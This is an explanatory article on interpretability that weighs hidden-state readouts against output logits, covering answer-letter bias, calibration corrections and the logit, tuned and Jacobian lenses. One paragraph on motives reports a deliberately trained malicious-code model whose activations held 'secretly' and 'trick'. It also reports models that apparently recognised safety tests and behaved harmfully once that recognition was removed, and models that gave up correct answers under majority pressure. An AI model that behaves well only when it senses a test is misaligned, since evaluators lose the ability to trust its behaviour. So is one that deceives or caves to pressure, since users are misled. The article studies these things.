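# Intermediate layers and output logits as evidence of a language model's latent reasoning

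## From hidden states to an answer: the two kinds of evidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a score, called a *logit*, for every word or piece of a word that might come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and every layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record them. A researcher who wants to know how a model reached an answer can look at the logits or at the activations that lead up to them. The two sometimes differ. For example, a middle layer can carry a correct answer, or a step of reasoning, that never appears in the model's text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have not settled which kind of evidence deserves more trust.

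### One question, followed through the layers

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands is". *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), the source of this slightly reworded example, used such questions to study models that debate one another. Two facts lead to the answer: the Sagrada Familia stands in Spain, and the capital of Spain is Madrid. Spain is the *bridge*, the intermediate step that connects the two facts and appears in neither the question nor the answer.

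The model first cuts the sentence into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector of thousands of numbers, then updates that vector at each layer. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*, and its value after a given layer is the *hidden state* at that layer.

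Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in information from the hidden states at earlier positions, never from later ones. The feed-forward part (usually "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Both parts add their result to the residual stream and leave the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, leaving out the rescaling steps inside each layer:

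$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so $h_\ell$ is the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers up to $\ell$. Information that the answer does not need can persist through many layers unless a later layer cancels it, which is one reason to expect middle layers to hold more than the answer shows.

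In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge, the intermediate answer, in six models with sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Their method takes a hidden state from one run, inserts it into an unrelated prompt and has the model describe it in words. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, they could read the bridge (John Lennon) at the last token of "Imagine" in 49% of the sentences that the model completed correctly. It first appeared around layer 8 on average. They could read the answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token of the whole sentence in 71% of cases, around layer 17. On this account, the model computes Spain in early layers at "Familia", attention carries the result to the final "is", and later layers there produce Madrid. In the other half of the correct completions, either the method missed the bridge or the model managed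 without it, and the 49% figure alone can't distinguish between the two.

The order also breaks down in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge became readable at the subject (between layers 5 and 6). They found no such reversal in two-step questions, so the staged picture fits the Sagrada Familia sentence but generalizes poorly to latent reasoning as a whole.

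### From the last hidden state to a word

After the final layer $L$, the model normalises the hidden state at the last position, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the *unembedding*. The result $z$ contains one logit for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, the *output distribution*:

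$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three tokens with made-up logits are enough to see what softmax does, though real vocabularies are much larger (between 128,256 and 262,144 tokens in the models that Ni and Zou tested).

| Token | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 5 | 148.4 | 0.867 |
| Barcelona | 3 | 20.1 | 0.117 |
| Rome | 1 | 2.7 | 0.016 |

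The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a gap of 2 always makes one token about 7.4 times as likely as the other. If something in the prompt raises the logit of Barcelona from 3 to 5, the probability of Madrid drops from 0.867 to about 0.50, even though Madrid's own logit has not changed. A low probability for the right answer can therefore mean weak support for it or strong support for another answer.

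Finally, the system picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the whole model again to get the next one.

### Five terms

*Latent reasoning* is the computation inside a model's activations that leads to an answer, whether or not any of it appears in writing. A model that computes Spain internally and then writes only "Madrid" has reasoned latently. A right answer doesn't prove this, because the training data may have mentioned the Sagrada Familia and Madrid together often enough for the model to link them directly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) therefore requires that the model write no intermediate text and be unable to guess the answer from only part of the question. Biran and colleagues applied this kind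 of filter when they excluded the "Imagine" sentence for any model that also produced Yoko Ono after "The spouse of Imagine is".

*Answer bias* is a systematic preference for some answers that does not come from the content of the question. For example, in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state for "broccoli" from a sentence that describes broccoli as purple and moved it into a question about broccoli's colour. The model still answered "green".

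Information is *decodable* if some method can recover it from a representation, whether or not the model uses it. The method may be a lens, which turns a hidden state into scores over the vocabulary, or a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) decoded the word "Spanish" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage. But when they replaced that representation with the one for French, the model still continued in fluent Spanish.

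A representation is *causally used* if changing it changes the model's later computation in the predicted way. In one experiment, "spider" was decodable from the model's middle layers as it processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the "spider" representation with the one for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

A readout is *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. In our example, a lens readout of "Spain" is faithful if the model used Spain to arrive at Madrid, and unfaithful if the model linked the basilica directly to Madrid and represented Spain without using it.

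It matters that the answer changes in the predicted way, because a large enough disturbance in the right layer will change almost any answer. Getting 6 instead of 8 after a spider-to-ant swap is harder to attribute to disturbance alone, because 6 is the only answer expected from that swap. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, add a category between decodable and used called causal influence: an edit to the activations changes the outcome, but this does not establish that the model relies on that representation without the edit. They claim decodability and influence for the models they studied, but expressly not use.

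### Three things called "the output"

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "output", which authors use for at least three different things. One is the written token, such as "Madrid". It carries very little information, and the answer to a yes/no question is only a single bit.

Another is the probability of a few answer tokens, such as "Yes" and "No" or the letters A to D. It shows how close the decision was, which the written token does not. For an answer $a$ of several tokens, researchers multiply the probabilities of its parts, each given the question $q$ and the parts before it:

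$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

The third is the full logit vector, which has a hundred thousand or more entries, most of them for tokens the model will never write in this context. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that accept both images and text, and asked one-word questions such as "is there a blue sphere?". The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly carried information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. From a larger set of top logits, simple classifiers could also recover the sphere's size and material, which the question had not asked about.

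A statement such as "the output does not show it" may be true of the written token but false of the logits. Any claim that hidden states outperform "the output" therefore has to specify whether that means the written token or the logits. If it means only the written token, the advantage may come from reading more numbers, much more than from depth in the network.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

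People who favour intermediate layers as evidence may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that these layers hold information that the answer does not show. The strong claim is that they are a less biased and more faithful record of the reasoning than the logits are.

The weak form has good support, and some of the clearest comes from *LLM judges*, language models that grade or compare texts. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 of them on a benchmark designed to make the worse of two answers look better. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while a probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. The probe's score overstates how well it detects quality, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. But after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface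 features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, also found that probes on the judge's activations usually agreed with expert ratings of summaries better than its reported scores did.

The weak form does not always hold, however. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage in reading the activations on two tasks where the judge scores a single answer against a rubric.

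The strong form needs much more evidence than the probe results provide. A probe is trained on human labels, and its accuracy measures what can be extracted from the activations, which the judge may not have used. Mukherjee and Sitaram's own data support this possibility. Across 39 judges, how early in the network an edit could flip a judge's verdict was almost unrelated to how much the probe improved on that verdict (rank correlation of 0.06).

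Hidden states can also contain bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) locates the bias of LLM judges in the hidden state, as an internal mapping from surface cues to predicted scores. The method used to read hidden states can add its own bias. In the broccoli experiment, the hidden state carried "purple", but the model's tendencies during decoding produced "green". Across their tests, Gong and colleagues found that such tendencies lowered the method's faithfulness by 18.84% on average. The strong form of the claim may still hold for a particular model and question, but this has to be shown in each case.

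### Knowledge, confidence and motives

How much this matters depends on what one wants to judge. The first case is knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from token probabilities (external knowledge) or from a probe on hidden states (internal knowledge). Over about 1,700 questions and three models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The weak form is enough for someone who wants to get better answers out of a model. Concluding that the model "knew"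 the answer and failed to give it requires the strong form, or at least evidence that the model's own computation uses what the probe found.

The evidence on confidence is mixed, even for the weak form. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that uses the first 48 tokens of a response, before any answer appears, to predict whether the eventual answer will be correct. The probe ranked a correct case above an incorrect one 75.8% of the time, against 64.1% for a classifier given only the text. The test set had only 45 incorrect answers, so the size of that lead is uncertain. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by only about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt. They did help predict whether a model would refuse to answer or make something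 up, by 7.4 points over a classifier given only the prompt's words. The paper offers a sensible explanation for the difference. Refusing is a decision the model makes, so its activations must encode it somewhere, whereas correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model need not represent.

Errors are more serious when the evidence concerns a model's motives, because they can wrongly implicate or clear the model. Gurnee and colleagues read words such as "secretly" and "trick" from the middle layers of a model that its developers had trained to write malicious code, and "fake" and "fictional" from models undergoing safety tests. When they removed those representations in the safety tests, the models sometimes showed harmful behaviour that they had not shown before. This is evidence that the representations influenced behaviour, and it is much stronger than the words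 alone. Three of the four models Ni and Zou tested still carried the original bridge in their middle layers after giving up a correct answer under pressure from a unanimous majority. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, "not a belief". A model that answers "Rome" while Spain remains decodable has kept a fact that leads to Madrid, but that falls short of privately believing that the answer is Madrid.

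## What output logits measure, and how they are biased

A language model learns by predicting the next token in text, so a logit measures how well a token continues the text. True continuations score higher only to the extent that they are also likely. After "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands is", the token "Madrid" competes with "Barcelona", but also with "the" and "located", either of which could begin a correct sentence, so a probability of 0.6 for "Madrid" doesn't mean that the model is 60% sure of the fact. That probability combines what the model computed about the question with preferences for certain words, letters and formats, and anyone who uses logits as evidence has to separate the two.

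### One answer in many wordings

Probabilities sum to one, so every valid wording of an answer takes probability from the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is right but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is the correct option, but it is a rare phrase and gets little probability, so a wrong option made of more common words can score higher.

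Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although the two mean nearly the same. The researchers then reversed the task and scored one fixed phrase, that the bar closed, after each reason. The phrase scored about −12 in both cases, because probability was no longer split between different wordings.

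Few datasets allow such a reversal, so they proposed dividing the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a neutral stub $x_0$, such as "the answer is:":

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)}$$

With the largest GPT-3, dividing by each answer's general likelihood raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases. If so, their general likelihood was useful information, and the division removed it.

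According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition between wordings can change the answer only when the total probability of strings outside the options exceeds the gap between the two leading options. Suppose "Madrid" has a probability of 0.50, "Barcelona" has 0.20, and strings outside the options share 0.25. Madrid would still lead even if all of that 0.25 belonged to Barcelona under other names.

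Wording also affects the scores of larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) introduces a method that scores each answer option by its best paraphrase. On four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, the method narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, which suggests that part of the gap came from wording. The method has to paraphrase every option, because paraphrasing only the correct one inflated scores by 5 to 9 points.

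### Frequent words and favoured letters

If the model only has to answer with a label, such as "Positive" or "B", different wordings of the same answer no longer split the probability, but the model can still be biased towards some labels. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally common topics. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and generally favoured labels that are frequent on the web. It also favoured the labels of the examples in the prompt, especially the last ones. When three of four example reviews were positive but the last was negative, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reordering the same examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

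In multiple-choice tests, models favor certain answer letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. Llama-30B answered 53.1% of them correctly in the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. Because A normally comes first, the model could be favoring either the letter or the position. In a test of GPT-3.5, shuffling the letters, so that B might label any position in the list, hardly changed the imbalance (the standard deviation of accuracy across letters went from 5.5 to 5.1 points), while removing the letters cut it to 1.0. GPT-3.5's bias was therefore mostly toward letters, but Llama-30B and some other models kept a clear preference for certain positions.

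Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, and rotated the options "heat", "light", "solar" and "electrical" through the four letters. The model answered A every time, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orders, "heat" still had between 32% and 44% of the probability, so the written letter hid a good deal of support for the right answer.

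Across 41 open models, in tests with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average with the letter that held the correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the same swing on MMLU for several newer and larger models:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning first |
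|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale reduces the bias. The direct answers support this only loosely, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 did worse than the 8-billion version. Written reasoning helped more consistently, though mainly in English. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2 still had a 20.8-point swing in Chinese. When models wrote the questions themselves, in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), larger models often showed a stronger preference than small ones for putting the correct answer at a particular letter.

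The effect of option order on written answers has nearly disappeared in the strongest model that Ok and colleagues tested. That model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed 1.6% of its MMLU answers when they reordered the options and 1.7% when they asked again in the same order. GPT-6 Luna changed 21.0% and 16.8%, so order had some effect, but much of the change was random. These figures count only changes in the written letter, and the logits could still contain a preference too weak to change it.

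### When the first token is not the answer

All these measurements depend on the answer being the first thing the model writes. Benchmarks often compare the logits of A, B, C and D at the first position of the reply, but assistants tend to open with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly". The comparison then ranks four tokens that the model would rarely write there.

*My Answer is C* (2024) reports that in instruction-tuned models, the first-token choice "heavily misrepresents" the written answer and is more biased toward particular answer letters. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the researchers varied the prompt, except in Mistral, the only model whose first-token choices matched its text.

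The probability a model gives to the first token of its answer can have little to do with whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma4-31B on school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned version gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003, but it solved nearly as many problems when forced to begin with one of the less likely tokens. Its first-token probabilities therefore mostly reflected its style of opening. The version without instruction tuning spread probability more evenly across opening tokens, and its success rate fell from 70.0% with the most likely token to 55.3% with the twentieth.

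### Confidence after post-training

Even at the right position, a probability may be too high or too low. A model is *calibrated* if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the distance between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

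ECE stands for expected calibration error, and zero is perfect.

*Base models*, which have only learned to predict text, are fairly well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from its top answer would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The researchers sampled many replies to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. By this measure, base models were calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned in writing first. This fits the explanation, because a model can correct its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it begins to write,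 which answer it will reach.

Calibration also worsened after *post-training*, the further training on instructions and ratings that turns a base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.2%, but the calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.137. For the smallest Gemma 3, the error rose from 0.062 to 0.421. On average, the training itself added 0.131 to the error, and the chat format added another 0.027.

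The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer as either the model's reply or the user's suggestion, then asked the model whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's reply. Since the answer was the same, this extra confidence can't be evidence about whether it is correct. Presenting the answer as the user's is an easy way to reduce the bias.

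One likely cause is the way developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. One possible remedy is to use the confidence of the better-calibrated base model, but this worked poorly in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026). On Qwen3 models, the base model's probabilities predicted correctness less well than how often repeated answers agreed.

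Overconfidence and letter bias need different corrections. Dividing all logits by the same number greater than one makes a model less confident but leaves its ranking of the options unchanged. A bias toward the letter A changes the ranking, so correcting it requires shifting the options' logits by different amounts.

### Evidence plus bias

The simplest model of such a preference treats the logit of an option $a$ as a sum of evidence from the question and a bias that is always there:

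$$z_a = s_a + b_a$$

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Spain and offers Barcelona as A and Madrid as B. The evidence is 1.0 for Barcelona and 1.4 for Madrid, and the model has a bias of 0.8 towards the letter A.

| | A (Barcelona) | B (Madrid) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence $s$ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Bias $b$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Logit $z = s + b$ | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability after subtracting $b$ | 0.40 | 0.60 |

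The model picks Barcelona with a probability of 60%, although its evidence favours Madrid. Subtracting the bias gives Madrid 60%. The bias changes the answer only because its size, 0.8, is greater than the 0.4 by which the evidence favours Madrid. Real models behave much like this. Ok and colleagues compared questions whose answers changed with the order of the options to questions whose answers did not. In about 85% of pairs with one question of each kind, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its two leading options.

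If researchers can measure a model's preference for an answer letter at the output, they can often remove it there, wherever in the network it arises. The preference alone is therefore not a reason to distrust the output and turn to earlier layers.

The logits for one question don't reveal the bias. A lead of 0.4 for A could come entirely from evidence, or from a bias toward A that outweighs evidence for B, so separating the two requires a second measurement. Zhao and colleagues estimated the bias using a prompt with no content. They kept the instructions and examples, replaced the review to be judged with "N/A", and found that GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Without evidence, the two labels should be equally likely, so the excess estimates the bias, about 0.48 on the logit scale. Dividing the probabilities of every later answer by those from the empty prompt is the same as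 subtracting $b$ from the logits. In the Madrid example, an empty prompt would give A 69% and B 31%, and dividing by these restores Madrid's lead.

The procedure is called *contextual calibration*, in the sense of zeroing a set of scales, and it doesn't ensure that confidence matches accuracy. It improved accuracy by up to 30 points in its developers' tests. When an answer has several tokens, the correction has to cover all of them, because no single token can represent the difference between labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" (*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025).

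The other way to find the bias is to swap the options, because the evidence moves with an option's content while the bias stays with the letter. With Barcelona at A, A leads by 0.4. After a swap, Madrid has 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2 at A and Barcelona has 1.0 at B, so A leads by 1.2. The average of the two leads, 0.8, is the bias, and half their difference, 0.4, is Madrid's real advantage. Zheng and colleagues generalised this to more options in a method called PriDe, which rotates the options so that each appears at every letter once, then averages the log probabilities for each letter. The evidence contributes the same total to every letter, so any differences between the averages come from the bias.

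### When the bias depends on the question

Rotating the options of a four-option question requires running the model four times. PriDe does this for only about 5% of the questions, then subtracts the average bias it finds from the model's option scores on the rest. This assumes that the bias is roughly the same across questions.

If the bias varies between questions, subtracting its average can make a right answer wrong. Suppose the bias towards A is 1.6 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half, so the average is 0.8. On a question with a bias of 1.6 where the evidence favours B by 0.4, A leads by 1.2. Subtracting 0.8 leaves A ahead by 0.4, so the answer is still wrong. On a question with no bias where the evidence favours A by 0.4, the model was right, but subtracting 0.8 puts B ahead by 0.4. Across these two questions, the model now chooses A and B equally often and so looks unbiased,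 even though both answers are wrong.

The results of Ok and colleagues look like a milder version of this. PriDe reduced the accuracy swing between letters from 16.7 to 9.6 points and raised accuracy by half a point. But the share of questions whose answer changed with the order of the options stayed about the same, because 3.5% of questions stopped changing their answer and 2.7% started. They did not establish how much of the remaining instability comes from preferences that vary by question and how much from errors in estimating the average.

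An empty prompt can go wrong for a related reason, because the model may treat its placeholder text as content. In tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, a prompt with "N/A" in both places tends to produce "entailment", perhaps because "N/A" does follow from "N/A". *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this failure and instead averages the model's scores over a batch of real questions. That works if the correct answers are spread evenly. If nine in ten are "yes", the average contains real evidence for "yes", and the correction removes it. For this reason, the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) warns that such corrections lower accuracy when the true labels are very unbalanced. The report's own method removes only part of the estimated bias, by dividing by the estimate raised to the power 0.75.

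In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared these methods with their own, which subtracts each option's mean log probability over 100 questions chosen so that every answer is correct equally often. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended heavily on the task. On yes/no questions about short stories, accuracy was 59.0% without correction and rose by 28.9 points with their method, 26.5 with batch calibration and 11.8 with the empty prompt. On four-option MMLU questions, their method and batch calibration changed accuracy by less than a point, and the empty prompt lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points. The instruction-tuned version was less biased before correction, and its accuracy never rose by more than 5.8 points.

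A correction also has to be measured again for each use. Bhatt and Ivanova moved correction terms from one dataset, model or prompt format to another and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10% between models or between prompt formats. Zheng and colleagues were more optimistic about transfer between subjects, though they also found some loss of accuracy when the subjects were far apart. The 80% threshold is strict, but these results suggest that the bias is not a fixed property of a model.

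The alternative is to estimate the bias separately for every question, which *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes as requiring too much computation to be practical if it takes repeated sampling. Two runs per question are sometimes enough. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, ran models with and without a passage that encourages a stereotype and subtracted the difference in logits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 61.5% to 31.7%. The size of that effect is doubtful, though, because at the strength used, the formula returns the logits from the run without the passage. The share should therefore have matched that run's 18.5%, and Xia does not explain the difference.

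For letter bias, the second run can present the options in reverse order. Multiplying each option's two probabilities cancels any preference that declines steadily from A to D, because an option that gains in one order loses as much in the other. A preference for the outer letters over the inner ones survives, because reversal swaps A with D and B with C. In tests by Ok and colleagues, reversal cut the swing between letters to 8.2 points, and to 5.3 when they applied PriDe first. Unlike PriDe alone, reversal also made answers change much less often with the order, and it raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

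However, many of the answers that became stable were wrong. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, more than accuracy did. In nine out of ten of these new cases, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice across orders. The evidence term probably favoured the wrong option in these cases, and subtracting a letter bias can't correct that.

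## Reading a layer in the model's own vocabulary: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Researchers have to read the hidden states to find out whether the model had the right answer at an earlier layer, because correcting a bias at the output can't reveal this. A lens lets them look up the score of "Spain" or "Madrid" at a middle layer, just as they can at the output.

The three best-known lenses all end with the model's own unembedding $W_U$. They differ in what they do to the hidden state $h_\ell$ beforehand:

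$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

The logit lens leaves the hidden state unchanged ($M_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero). The tuned lens trains $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The Jacobian lens computes $M_\ell$ from the model itself and has no $b_\ell$. The same layer can appear to contain Spain, Madrid or nonsense, depending on the lens.

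### The logit lens

The simplest lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. It starts from the fact that the final hidden state is the current one plus whatever the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

Here $F_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$. The logit lens sets the sum to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers.

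On GPT-2, the results were often sensible. When the model read "an aut" in a text about GPT-3, earlier layers continued it as "autoreceptor" and later ones as "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million", which is wrong but the right kind of word. The lens also missed things. In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The model must have carried it in some other form until then. nostalgebraist warned from the start that the lens shows only some of what the activations contain.

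Layers may share a format because each one only adds to the residual stream, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a shared format isn't necessary. A network that rotated its hidden states at every layer could compute exactly the same answers and be unreadable with this lens.

A model with two dimensions and two tokens illustrates the problem. If we ignore normalisation and let $W_U$ be the identity, the first number in the final hidden state is the score for Spain and the second is the score for France. But one middle layer stores Spain in the second number, so its hidden state is (0, 2) once the model has computed the answer, Spain. At that layer, the logit lens gives Spain a score of 0 and France a score of 2, which makes the probability of France 88%. The later layers then add (2, −2), so the final hidden state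 is (2, 0) and the model gives Spain a probability of 88%.

A researcher who relied on the logit lens would conclude that the model first favoured France and then corrected itself, although it never represented France at all. The remedy is to account for what the later layers do. In this model, a small increase in the second number at the middle layer produces an equal increase in the first number at the output, and vice versa. A table of such effects is a *Jacobian*, and here it swaps the two axes:

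$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying $J$ before the unembedding gives Spain.

In real models, the format of hidden states changes with depth. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the statistics of hidden states differ more the farther apart two layers are, often with a sharp change at the final layer. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token.

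They also measured how far the lens favours some tokens over others. For each token $v$, they averaged its probability over a large body of text, once at the model's output, $p(v)$, and once through the lens at layer $\ell$, $q_\ell(v)$. They compared the two averages using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are equal:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

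For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave the tokens the model typically predicts a geometric average of about 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability the output gave them. The outputs of two quite different models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If the logit lens shows a preference for the letter A at a middle layer, the lens itself may therefore be the cause.

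### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues fixed this by training. For each layer, they learned a matrix $M_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ that bring the lens's readout as close as possible to the model's final output distribution $p$ at the same position:

$$\min_{M_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p\,\|\,\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Training the tuned lens takes only 250 steps and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. Its target is the model's own output rather than a human label, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks.

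The tuned lens is the right tool for finding out how early the output becomes predictable, but a poor one for finding out what the model has computed so far, because it is trained to match the output, including its faults. "Unbiased" here means that the lens agrees with the output on average. If the output favours the letter A, training pushes the lens to favour A too, at any layer from which a linear map can predict that preference. The bias then seems to be present in layers that may have nothing to do with it.

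The tuned lens can also skip a step of reasoning. Suppose a layer separately represents that the Sagrada Familia sentence concerns Spain and that the answer should be a capital. A linear map can add up the scores each token gets for fitting each fact. The scores below are made up.

| Information in the layer | Madrid | Barcelona | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The answer is a capital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
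| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Madrid comes out on top, even though the model has not yet looked up any capital. The lens has done the last step itself.

Gurnee and colleagues saw this kind of error when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. From 38% of the model's depth onward, the tuned lens gave "red", the final answer. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

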